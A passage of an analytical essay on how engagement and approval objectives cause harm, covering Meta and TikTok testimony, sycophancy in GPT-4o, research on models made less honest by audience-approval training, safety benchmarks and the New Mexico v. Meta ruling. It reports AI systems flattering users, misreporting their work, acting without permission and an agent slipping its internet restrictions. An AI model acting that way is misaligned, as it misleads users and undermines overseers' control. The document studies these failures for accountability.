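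Béjar described a similar culture under oath in August 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by US states. He said that the culture Zuckerberg had created made it "practically impossible" to deliver features that addressed well-being and safety, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Meta's lawyer told the court that the company was sensitive to the risks to teenagers, tried to address them and didn't deceive the public. In his earlier Senate testimony, Béjar had suggested that such work was difficult because Meta's metrics determine its priorities and how many people work in each department, so inside the company "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist". His evidence is first-hand and consistent over several years, but he left in 2021 and can't speak from experience about what Meta has done since.

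### What TikTok insiders described

Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommendation system from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that its engineers saw each piece of content as just an ID number and relied on separate safety teams to remove harmful posts. TikTok tried to improve the algorithm almost every week. Over time, Ding saw more borderline posts, which appeared only after a user had been browsing for a while.

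His account is an impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that a test account that records only the first twenty videos would miss such posts. If TikTok tested each weekly version separately, small increases could also have gone unnoticed, as described above, though Ding doesn't say how TikTok ran its tests.

In 2025, a member of TikTok's trust and safety staff, whom the BBC calls Nick, showed its reporters an internal dashboard of complaints. A case in which someone had mocked a politician by comparing him to a chicken had a higher priority for review than reports from two teenagers. One, a 16-year-old in Iraq, said an account was sharing sexualised images purporting to be of her. The other, a 17-year-old in France, reported bullying and impersonation. Nick says his team asked to put cases involving young people first and managers refused. He thinks TikTok wanted good relations with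 politicians to avoid regulation or bans. He also says staff cuts and the replacement of some moderators with AI have made it harder to deal with harmful material, which he believes is increasing.

The reporters saw the priority labels for themselves. The reasons for them, the refusal and the effect of the cuts rest on Nick's word.

TikTok calls the claims fabricated and says they misrepresent how its moderation works. It says dedicated teams handle child safety cases in parallel, so a low priority in one team's queue doesn't delay them. The dashboard covers only the cases of Nick's team, so it can't show whether this is true. A record of when someone at TikTok first reviewed the Iraqi girl's complaint, and when the images came down, would settle the question for her case. The average delay for all such complaints would be even more useful.

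The company also points out that teenagers' accounts have more than 50 safety features and settings on by default. The number of features is poor evidence of safety, since each could have little effect. *Measuring Risk* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, compares the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok publish in the European Union with internal documents from American lawsuits. It finds significant gaps between the protections the companies describe and how well those protections work, including screen-time tools and break reminders. A safety feature needs an A/B test as much as a new ranking weight does, and companies should report how much harm the feature prevents.

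Court records have since added written evidence from inside TikTok. *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (McQue, 2026) reports that employees warned about minors appearing in sexual content that viewers could pay to access, which would also have earned the company money, and about users under 18 getting round age restrictions and stopping their parents from reviewing their activity. One executive wrote about spending months "fighting about fixing this" with people who didn't think the harms were severe enough. The staff in that dispute already knew about the danger but disagreed over how much of it was acceptable, which a margin set before launch is supposed to settle.

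## Chat assistants trained on user approval

A chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes its answers instead of picking from existing posts, but its makers also have to decide what to reward. One measure is user approval, which is easy to collect in large quantities. It has the same weakness as likes on a post, because people can approve of something that harms them.

### How approval becomes a reward

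Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles, and whether users like them. The weights on these signals shape the assistant much as the weights in a value model shape a feed.

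Some signals come from people who compare two answers, A and B. Engineers usually train a reward model on these choices by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If raters choose A 73 per cent of the time, its reward has to be 1 point higher than B's. Nothing in the formula depends on why they chose it, so an answer earns the same reward for being more flattering as for being more accurate.

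Suppose a user asks a model about her plan to put her savings into a café, and it gives one candid answer and one flattering one. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward (accuracy, helpfulness, safety) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Predicted chance of a thumbs-up | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Total with weights of 1 and 0.5 | 1.075 | 1.025 |
| Total with weights of 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.835 | 0.845 |

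With a weight of 0.5 on approval, the candid answer still scores higher. If some other change reduces the weight on the main reward to 0.7, the flattering answer scores higher, even though the weight on approval is the same. A mistake like this in a feed puts the wrong post on top, whereas in training it changes how the model answers in general, including on subjects that no rater saw.

The result is usually called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval, for example by exploiting quirks in the people who rate it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred in the data that companies train on. People also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

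*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with retention as its target would still have rewarded sycophancy.

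### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two accounts within a week of the launch. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, more specific account, OpenAI says it had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

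That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It also didn't say how heavily it weighted the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The review before launch had four parts, and the update got through all of them:

- Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good.
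- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress.
- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model.
- Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had mixed views. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone.

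No test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't part of the launch process. Managers therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's unease, and they decided to launch. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test couldn't have settled the matter, because it measured users' approval, which the company had just trained the model to win. Facebook made a similar mistake when it judged corrections to its "meaningful social interactions" formula by that formula's own metric. An independent check would have had to measure something else, such as whether the model told people with bad plans that their plans were bad.

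By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even if they are hard to quantify and the A/B results are good. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases run an early trial with volunteers.

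These rules address the actual failure. The first account's remedy, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, is less convincing because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were satisfied and wanted to come back.

### What came out later

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, based on interviews with current and former employees. They report that in the A/B test, users were more likely to return daily to the new version, which staff called HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI says its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but the employees' accounts suggest that some staff had understood the problem quite well and that the company released HH because its metrics were better.

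The same article describes a memo from October 2025 in which the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that the company faced more competitive pressure than ever. One of the goals was to raise daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That target recreates the incentive that had favoured HH, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened any safeguard.

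OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a score of 0.145 on a sycophancy test and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early measurements on real conversations, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones. The comparison is with a version of GPT-4o from after the rollback, so the improvement isn't inflated by using the withdrawn version as the baseline. But OpenAI wrote the test, ran it and defined what counts as sycophantic.

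### Competing for a simulated audience

OpenAI's accounts describe a single accident at one company. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried to produce the same effect deliberately. They trained models to win over an audience, then checked whether the models had become less honest.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories. The model being trained wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article, and the simulated people gave their thoughts and each picked one. The simpler of two training methods used the messages that the majority preferred. The second, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought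 of each message.

A third model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about 1,024 new items per task for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. An untrained model would win 50 per cent of contests against an equal model.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Type of harm | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
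| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Disinformation or misrepresentation rose in five of the six rows. Populist rhetoric in the election task and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media also rose for both models. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it changed the stated death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

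The paper's abstract makes the results seem larger and more consistent than they are. It reports a "7.5% engagement boost", but this means 7.5 percentage points above an even split of contests, and nobody measured sales, votes or clicks. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation is real, but it amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. The abstract also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes from Llama with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation from Qwen, which was trained by a different method and gained only 2.4 points in votes.

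The sales result is especially fragile because the reported 14 per cent rise depends on only one of El and Zou's three runs of the check. In the other two, the check flagged 2.54 per cent of Llama's pitches both before and after text-feedback training.

The simulated audience is another reason for doubt. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and education instead of life stories, the trained models won at least as often on average, and misrepresentation and populism rose again. But disinformation in the election task didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou conclude that the effect depends on the audience and the type of harm. They also acknowledge that real people can use outside knowledge to catch and punish a false claim, whereas the simulated people chose between messages without seeing the facts behind them.

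In one check, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly the rate in simulation. That supports using the simulation as a guide to what sells, but El and Zou ran no such check for elections or social media. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would also have helped show how much of the change comes from the competition and how much from any further training.

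The study is therefore moderate evidence that training for an audience's approval can make a model less honest even if nobody asks it to lie. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real product. El and Zou also found that safeguards were uneven. When they tried to train one of OpenAI's models through its commercial service, OpenAI blocked the election task, but they met no comparable barrier for the sales or social media tasks.

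### Scoring help and harm separately

A single preference label combines how useful an answer is with how much harm it might do. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Safe RLHF*, mentioned earlier for its Lagrangian update. People judged each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the first set of judgements and a cost model on the second, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for safe ones. They then trained the assistant to maximise reward while keeping its average cost below a limit.

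After three rounds of training a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, and people also found the final model more helpful. The adjustable λ gave a better balance than fixed penalty weights. But many test prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, and the starting model had little safety training, so large gains were relatively easy to achieve. The cost model also learned only the harms that its labellers had in mind, such as violence and crime, so it would not penalise flattery if nobody labelled it as harmful.

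As in a feed, a limit on average harm can still let through a few very harmful answers. *Enhancing Safety in RLHF via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the constraint to each prompt instead, so very safe answers to other prompts can't offset a harmful one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that trains a model against a pessimistic estimate of its cost and then tests it on held-out data. The model passes only if the upper confidence bound on its cost is below the limit, so inconclusive data count as a failure, as they do in a non-inferiority test.

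For GPT-5, OpenAI stopped training the model to choose only between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A very helpful but dangerous answer might get 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while a cautious answer that still gives some help gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Extra helpfulness therefore can't make up for an unsafe answer, as it could if the company only subtracted a small penalty.

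Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, added filters that check what users ask and what the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in automated tests these filters cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. All these methods need someone to define the harm beforehand, and sycophancy is harder to define than instructions for a weapon because the same encouraging sentence can be kind to one user and reckless for another.

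### Does safety training make models less capable?

The alignment tax, sometimes called the safety tax, is the performance a model loses by becoming safer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports an early case, in which training on human preferences made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in recovered most of the lost performance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that training on human preferences hurt small models but helped large ones on most tests.

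Safety training again reduced performance in models that reason step by step before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model for safety. Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy on reasoning tests by about 31 percentage points. Training on examples that reasoned their way to a safe answer lowered accuracy by about 7 points but left many more harmful answers. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) then reported in *STAR-1* that training on a thousand carefully chosen examples of safe reasoning improved safety by 40 per cent on average and lowered reasoning scores by only 1.1 per cent.

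How much performance a model loses from safety training depends heavily on the method, and the large losses came from crude methods. A company can avoid the 31-point loss by using a better method, so that figure doesn't justify skipping safety training.

Filters, monitoring and security rules leave a model's abilities intact, but they can use more computing power, block ordinary requests and delay research. Anthropic's first classifiers needed 23.7 per cent more computing power and made the assistant refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. A version from 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, checked conversations with a fortieth of the computing power of a simpler design and wrongly refused about 0.05 per cent of traffic. OpenAI's monitoring of its own most capable models needs much more computing power. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training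 run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, and the stricter security rules have also delayed research.

Assistants that carry out long tasks may face a newer trade-off between safety and performance. An assistant that stops to ask for permission finishes less work on its own, while one that never gives up has more chances to do something its user didn't authorise. Few public measurements of this trade-off exist, although it contributed to a major release decision in 2026.

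### Safety scores that rise with capability

To know whether safety training works, a company needs tests that measure only safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether existing tests do this. They gave dozens of models a set of capability tests, combined the results into one capability score per model, and calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

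Scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. More capable models did better on TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, largely because they knew more. A company could train a bigger model, do no safety work and report progress on such a benchmark. Other safety tests showed little connection with capability, and more capable models did worse on one that measured dangerous knowledge about weapons. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that researchers concentrate on the problems that scale alone doesn't solve.

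*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by some of the same researchers, follows their earlier advice by measuring honesty separately from accuracy. The test records a model's answer without pressure, then pressures it to say something else, and counts a lie if the two answers conflict. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Buyers and regulators should therefore ask how much of the rise in a safety score would have come from greater capability alone.

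A benchmark that correlates highly with model capability is poor evidence that a company has invested in safety, or that its next, more capable model will be safe in other ways. The benchmark can still be useful, because users benefit from fewer falsehoods whatever the cause.

### When to release a model

In April 2025, the month of the GPT-4o update, Criddle reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Criddle attributed the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had automated many tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves the least time on problems that nobody has yet written a test for.

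OpenAI met such problems again the next year. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work on one task for a long time. Staff saw failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use. Using the model internally first kept these failures from reaching customers.

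In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. It didn't always tell users accurately what it had done, and it sometimes acted without permission or used outside tools unsafely. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task got hard, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

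The decision shows that internal tests can stop a launch at a company under strong competitive pressure. But it was an easier case than GPT-4o. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so safety and commercial interest both favored stopping the launch. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision as normal business because the model would not have been good for users. A model that users love but that harms them would be a harder test. The decision was also easier because the company hopes to reuse the underlying model, so it lost mostly time rather than its investment.

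Comparing a model with the previous one is also a weak standard if the previous one had problems. Mint notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a training run may begin or continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation first, ideally a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls them an aspiration and doubts that it can make them as rigorous for AI, because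 each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the fullest account of the procedure. After the team writes its safety case, a colleague looks for flaws in it, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The senior person in charge of the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that this rule matters a great deal, because without it pay and promotion would reward only the finished AI model.

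If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. This is a stronger safeguard than relying on busy people to stop valuable work, and a recent incident gave OpenAI reason to want it. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. According to Mint, an agent in training got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, and the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

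The commentator thezvi welcomes the guidelines but would count an attempted breach as an incident even when the safeguards stop it, and would give more people a veto, ideally including the board. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They therefore wouldn't have determined whether to launch the sycophantic GPT-4o.

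OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends safety reviews to internal use and public release, and says that the stronger requirements slow down the company's releases. A safety group inside OpenAI "may" review the decisions and a committee of its foundation's board "may" oversee them, so the company can decide which launches get that scrutiny. OpenAI also still judges its own evidence.

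OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that pausing work on the company's most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost", and that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards. This is the situation in the race model described earlier. The natural remedy, which OpenAI proposes, is common standards that every developer has to meet before passing certain levels of capability. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, though it says it decided this independently of any safety incidents.

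OpenAI wants to base the levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity also measures only capability. It could be used to decide when a company must produce evidence of safety, but that evidence would have to come from other tests. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

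## What courts, regulators and auditors can require

OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce its limits. Social media companies already answer to courts and regulators, which can order a company to change its ranking objective, for example by giving harm a weight. They can also order changes to the features around the feed, such as notifications and default settings, or demand money and disclosure and leave the company to decide what else to change. New Mexico asked a judge to order a new objective, which would have affected every post the feed ranks, but he refused.

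### Two trials in New Mexico

In 2023, investigators at the New Mexico Department of Justice created a profile of a 13-year-old girl. *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026) reports that adults soon flooded the profile with images and solicitations. The state sued Meta in December 2023, and the court split the case into two trials.

In the first, a jury considered whether Meta had broken a consumer protection law by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, $375 million in total. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms but would have stayed away if they had been properly informed of the risks. Because the verdict was about what Meta told people, the company could in principle obey that law by describing the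 risks honestly and leaving the feed as it was.

In the second trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, had to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, which New Mexico law defines as an unreasonable interference with a right held by the general public. A judge can order whoever causes a nuisance to stop it and repair the harm. The state wanted Meta to optimise its recommendations to minors for what it called "integrity" instead of engagement. It also wanted an end to infinite scroll and autoplay, and a court-appointed monitor with access to Meta's internal systems. AP (2026) reports that the state's plan for repairing the harm would have cost Meta $3.7 billion.

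Meta called the demands technically impractical and said it might have to withdraw from New Mexico. It also said it had already introduced many of the protections the state wanted, including 13 in the past year.

### The evidence about engagement

Judge Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled on 6 August 2026 in case D-101-CV-2023-02838. His decision, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), cites an internal Meta presentation from June 2023. The presentation said that teenagers had worse experiences than adults with the problems Meta's integrity teams work on, and that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms who testified for the state, said that Meta could build safety more directly into what it optimises, ask users more often what they value, and measure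 value over longer periods. He had found that Meta usually relied on very short experiments.

The most specific evidence concerned recommendations of people. In an internal study from 2019, 26 per cent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children to exploit, belonged to teenagers. The ruling gives no figure for ordinary adults, so we can't tell how much more often groomers received such recommendations. In 2020 an employee wrote in a chat that the People You May Know feature was responsible for 80 per cent of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. A remark in a chat is weaker evidence than a study, but both suggest that Meta's recommendations helped such adults find minors. This happens because a system that predicts engagement will recommend more children's accounts to an adult who engages with them.

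The evidence on mental health was more disputed. Zachary Ward, another of the state's experts, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's pupils. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media, and that these children made up 21 per cent of those with any such concern. That would mean nearly half of all children in that age group had a concern, so the definition must be broad. Ward adjusted for the other influences that the survey recorded, but a survey can't record all of them, and some teenagers may use social media more because they are unhappy. His estimates cover social media as a whole, so they don't isolate Meta's share or the effect of its ranking weights.

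Three experts for Meta testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive because it left out much of the evidence, such as what doctors and teachers in the state had seen. He also argued that, whatever the exact percentages, features that count popularity and encourage use at all hours were highly likely to increase anxiety, depression and loss of sleep. That is a reasonable basis for acting on notifications at night, but a weaker one for choosing a ranking formula, because none of this evidence compares formulas.

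Lubin (2026), in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, argues against assessing harm by looking at the average user. Lubin, who testified for the state, cites a 2017 email exchange about an internal estimate that 1.3 per cent of people in the United States spent 30 or more hours a week on the app. Adam Mosseri, now head of Instagram, wrote that this "sounds like a lot". The employee who had done the research replied that whether the group was big enough to justify a response was a judgement call. An average over all users can hide serious harm to a group of that size.

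### Meta as a polluting factory

Meta argued that no public right was at stake. Its lawyer asked whether bars are a public nuisance because drinking leads to fatal car crashes, and said that injured users could sue individually. Meta also compared itself to a factory to argue that judges have limited power over a nuisance. It said a court can make a factory stop polluting but can't close it, obstruct its production or make its owner pay for unrelated illnesses.

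Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against the company. He likened the platforms to a factory, the posts and advertisements to its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation to its pollution. The harm spread beyond the platforms to schools, hospitals and the police, who had to deal with it. He found a nuisance because the "purpose and effect" of the platforms was to maximise engagement, even at the expense of teenagers' health and safety.

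Other causes of the crisis didn't excuse Meta, because under New Mexico law a defendant's conduct doesn't have to be the only cause of a harm, and a defendant is responsible even when the people it harms were already vulnerable. The judge did agree that poverty, abuse and rival apps also contribute to the crisis, and that more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok daily than Instagram.

The public nuisance theory is new, and courts may reject it. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told AP that nuisance "is not well accepted as applied to the internet". In *Lessons from New Mexico*, Calvert (2026) objects to states using nuisance law to get judges to impose design changes on companies whose business is speech.

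### What the judge ordered and what he refused

The table compares the main requests with the outcome.

| Request | Outcome | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Rank minors' feeds for "integrity" instead of engagement | Refused | The objective |
| End infinite scroll and autoplay for minors | Refused | Features |
| Never recommend minors' accounts to unconnected adults | Granted | Which accounts the recommender may show |
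| No push notifications to minors at night or in school hours | Granted, except for urgent alerts and messages from connections | Features |
| Hide "like" counts from minors | Granted by default; a parent can allow them | Features |
| Limit minors to 90 hours a month | Granted, for Facebook and Instagram combined | Total use |
| Appoint a child safety monitor | Refused | Oversight |
| Pay $3.7 billion to repair the harm | Reduced to $567 million | Money |

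Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment. Biedscheid shortened the state's 15-year plan to five years, left out the construction of new clinics and reduced the amount because other companies share the blame. With the earlier penalty, the total is $942 million, or about $4,800 for each of the 195,453 teenagers in New Mexico who used Instagram in a typical month in early 2024.

The judge also adopted many protections that Meta had proposed or already introduced. Including them in the order means that for five years Meta can't weaken them without the consent of the state or the court. It also prevents one team at the company from quietly undoing another team's work on these protections.

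The 90-hour monthly limit averages three hours a day, so a teenager who spends two hours a day on the apps will never reach it. According to Lubin, the most active 1 per cent of teenagers in New Mexico spent more than 30 hours a week on Facebook and Instagram between 2020 and 2024. That is about 129 hours a month, so the limit would cut their use by at least 30 per cent. Restricting the heaviest users is sensible if they suffer most, but the limit doesn't control what time of day they use the apps. In 2022 Meta estimated that 7.4 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users were on the app late enough to lose sleep. The order will stop notifications after 10 p.m., but teenagers can still spend three hours scrolling after midnight.

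One part of the order sets a safety target, requiring Meta to improve the rate at which it detects new images of child sexual abuse by at least 5 per cent within five years. The rate depends on how many images Meta misses, and the order doesn't explain how the company should estimate that number. Meta also reports its own detection rate, so the target may be easy to meet without a real improvement in detection.

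### Why he left the algorithm alone

Two federal protections shaped the ruling. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, including a publisher's choices about what to print.

MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* reports that Meta argued that complaints about "addiction" are really complaints about users' posts, and that both laws therefore protect the company. Judge Biedscheid rejected this as a defence against the claim as a whole, because he decided that the duty Meta had allegedly broken came from designing the product, not from its role as a publisher. He relied on decisions from other courts. One denied Snapchat immunity for a filter that recorded users' speed and allegedly encouraged them to drive dangerously.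 Another denied TikTok immunity for recommending a video of a "Blackout Challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died copying it.

Meta's own research supports him on notifications. A May 2020 presentation included a diagram with arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. If a company can change how long people stay without changing any posts, the posts can't fully explain how long people stay.

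When deciding remedies, however, the judge sorted features by how closely they affect the presentation of posts. Notifications and "like" counts affect it least, so he could restrict them. Infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations determine which posts people see and how, so restricting those would probably violate both laws. His other reasons for refusing to change the algorithm were that the state's requests were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and that granting them would interfere with Meta's business so much that it would be like putting the factory into receivership.

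The complaint about vagueness is partly justified. Salvatore (2026) reports that a computer science expert asked the court to make Meta's formula for minors prioritise safety as much as engagement. This is the idea behind a safety-weighted objective, but "as much" is undefined until someone chooses the units. In the earlier example of penalty weights, which used three invented posts, engagement is a score of up to 10 and harm is a probability. If both have a weight of 1, the most harmful post still ranks first, by 9.70 to 8.95. If the court instead measured both in standard deviations, equal weights would reduce engagement by about 41 per cent in the simple model described in the section on costs. The same wording could therefore have allowed Meta to claim compliance without changing anything, or the state to demand a drastic change.

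The judge rejected the state's request for a monitor for similar reasons. Someone who monitors a factory usually measures a known pollutant against a known limit, but the state wanted its monitor to decide both what to measure and what limit to apply.

The state could have made its request more precise by asking for a harm limit, such as a ceiling on the share of teenagers who see ten or more crash-diet videos in a day, with outside reviewers labelling random samples. Meta could then have met the limit however it liked. This would have answered the complaint about vagueness but not the one about free speech, because a court would still have had to decide which lawful videos count as harmful. A ceiling on minors' use between midnight and 5 a.m. avoids this problem because it applies regardless of what the posts are about. The judge was willing to limit total hours, so he might have accepted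 it.

The judge did restrict a recommender by barring Meta from recommending a minor's account to an unconnected adult, however much engagement Meta predicts. This restriction is a filter in the sense used earlier. Compliance with the state's request was easy to check, because an account either appears among someone's recommendations or doesn't. The request also addressed the harm for which the state had its most direct evidence about the algorithm.

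The free-speech argument is less settled than the outcome suggests. Biedscheid wrote only that the state's requests would "likely" violate the two laws. Lubin points out that the judge had argued forcefully that Section 230 doesn't protect design choices, then declined to restrict the most important ones. In the case about the ten-year-old girl, the court denied TikTok immunity because the recommendations were TikTok's own expression. That reasoning removes Section 230 protection but strengthens the company's First Amendment claim. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated feeds that apply a platform's own content standards as expression, but left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. An objective based only on engagement may therefore have less First Amendment protection than one that also demotes harmful posts. Meta's feeds do both,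 so it isn't clear how the distinction would apply to them.

### Ruling on one company at a time

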